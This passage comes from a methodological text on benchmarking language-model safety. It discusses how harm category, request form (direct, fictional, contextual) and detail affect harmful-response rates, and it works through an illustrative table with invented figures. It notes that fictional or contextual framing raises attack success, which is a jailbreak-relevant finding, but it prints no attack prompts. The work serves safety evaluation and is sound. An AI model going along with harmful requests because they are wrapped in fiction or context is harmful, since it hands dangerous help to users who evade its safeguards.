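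In practice, the requests will differ in other ways. A question about medicine has more innocent uses than one about nerve gas, whatever the template. The rules for passing may differ too. On AILuminate, a disclaimer can make specialized advice acceptable, but not help with a weapon. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repeating the same procedure in a new setting doesn't guarantee a valid measurement.

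The effect of form may also depend on the harm, as in these invented rates:

| Rate of harmful responses | Direct question | Fictional scene |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2% | 20% |
| Cybercrime | 5% | 10% |

The fictional scene makes the self-harm requests 2.5 logits harder to answer safely and the cybercrime requests 0.7 logits harder. The model is weaker on cybercrime in direct questions and on self-harm in fiction, so an average over the two forms would mostly reflect the proportion of direct and fictional prompts. The crossed design usefully reveals such reversals.

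Three existing benchmarks use parts of this design, but none of them crosses harm, form of request and detail together. SORRY-Bench uses the same forms of request in every category, and HarmLevelBench crosses topics with levels of harm. For AILuminate, three suppliers each wrote roughly the same number of prompts and spread them evenly over the hazards and two types of user, one who asks plainly and one who adds a misleading context. That prevents one supplier's style from dominating a hazard, but the suppliers could still choose different forms of request for different hazards.

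### A worked category table

Until such a benchmark exists, developers can report the different comparisons of category results separately. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts in each of four categories, with one attempt per prompt, and 20 named reference models have answered the same prompts.

| Category | ASR (95% interval) | Reference ASR | Logits worse than reference (95% interval) | Reference models with a lower ASR |
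|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 3.0% (2.1–4.3%) | 1.0% | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.48) | 19 of 20 |
| Self-harm | 5.0% (3.8–6.5%) | 5.0% | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | 10 of 20 |
| Cybercrime | 12.0% (10.1–14.2%) | 10.0% | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.40) | 12 of 20 |
| Professional advice | 40.0% (37–43%) | 55.0% | −0.61 (−0.73 to −0.48) | 4 of 20 |

The intervals treat the reference rates as exact and the responses as independent. A developer with the individual responses could get better intervals by repeatedly resampling the prompts and recalculating the rates for both the model and the reference models from each sample. The last column is a useful check on the logits because it doesn't depend on the unit of either scale.

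The model gives harmful responses most often on professional advice, but it does better there than most of the reference models. Its rate of harmful responses is lowest on weapons, the only category in which nearly every reference model does better. The developer could fairly report both findings and note that the table doesn't show which category has the harder prompts. The report should also name the judge and the versions of the reference models, explain where the prompts came from and give the judge's error rates for each category.

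The weapons result depends on about 20 more harmful responses than the reference rate would predict, so a few judging errors could change it. Since the judge flagged only 30 of the 1,000 responses, experts could read all 30 and a sample of the unflagged ones. They should check the reference models' responses in the same way, or the correction would favour the new model.

The developer should then split each row by form of request. Suppose half the weapons prompts are direct and half are contextual. The model's rate on direct prompts is 1%, close to the reference's 0.8%. On contextual prompts it is 5%, compared with 1.2% for the reference. Nearly all the excess over the reference comes from contextual requests. If the other categories show the same pattern, the model probably has a general problem with contextual requests, and more safety training on weapons alone may not fix it.
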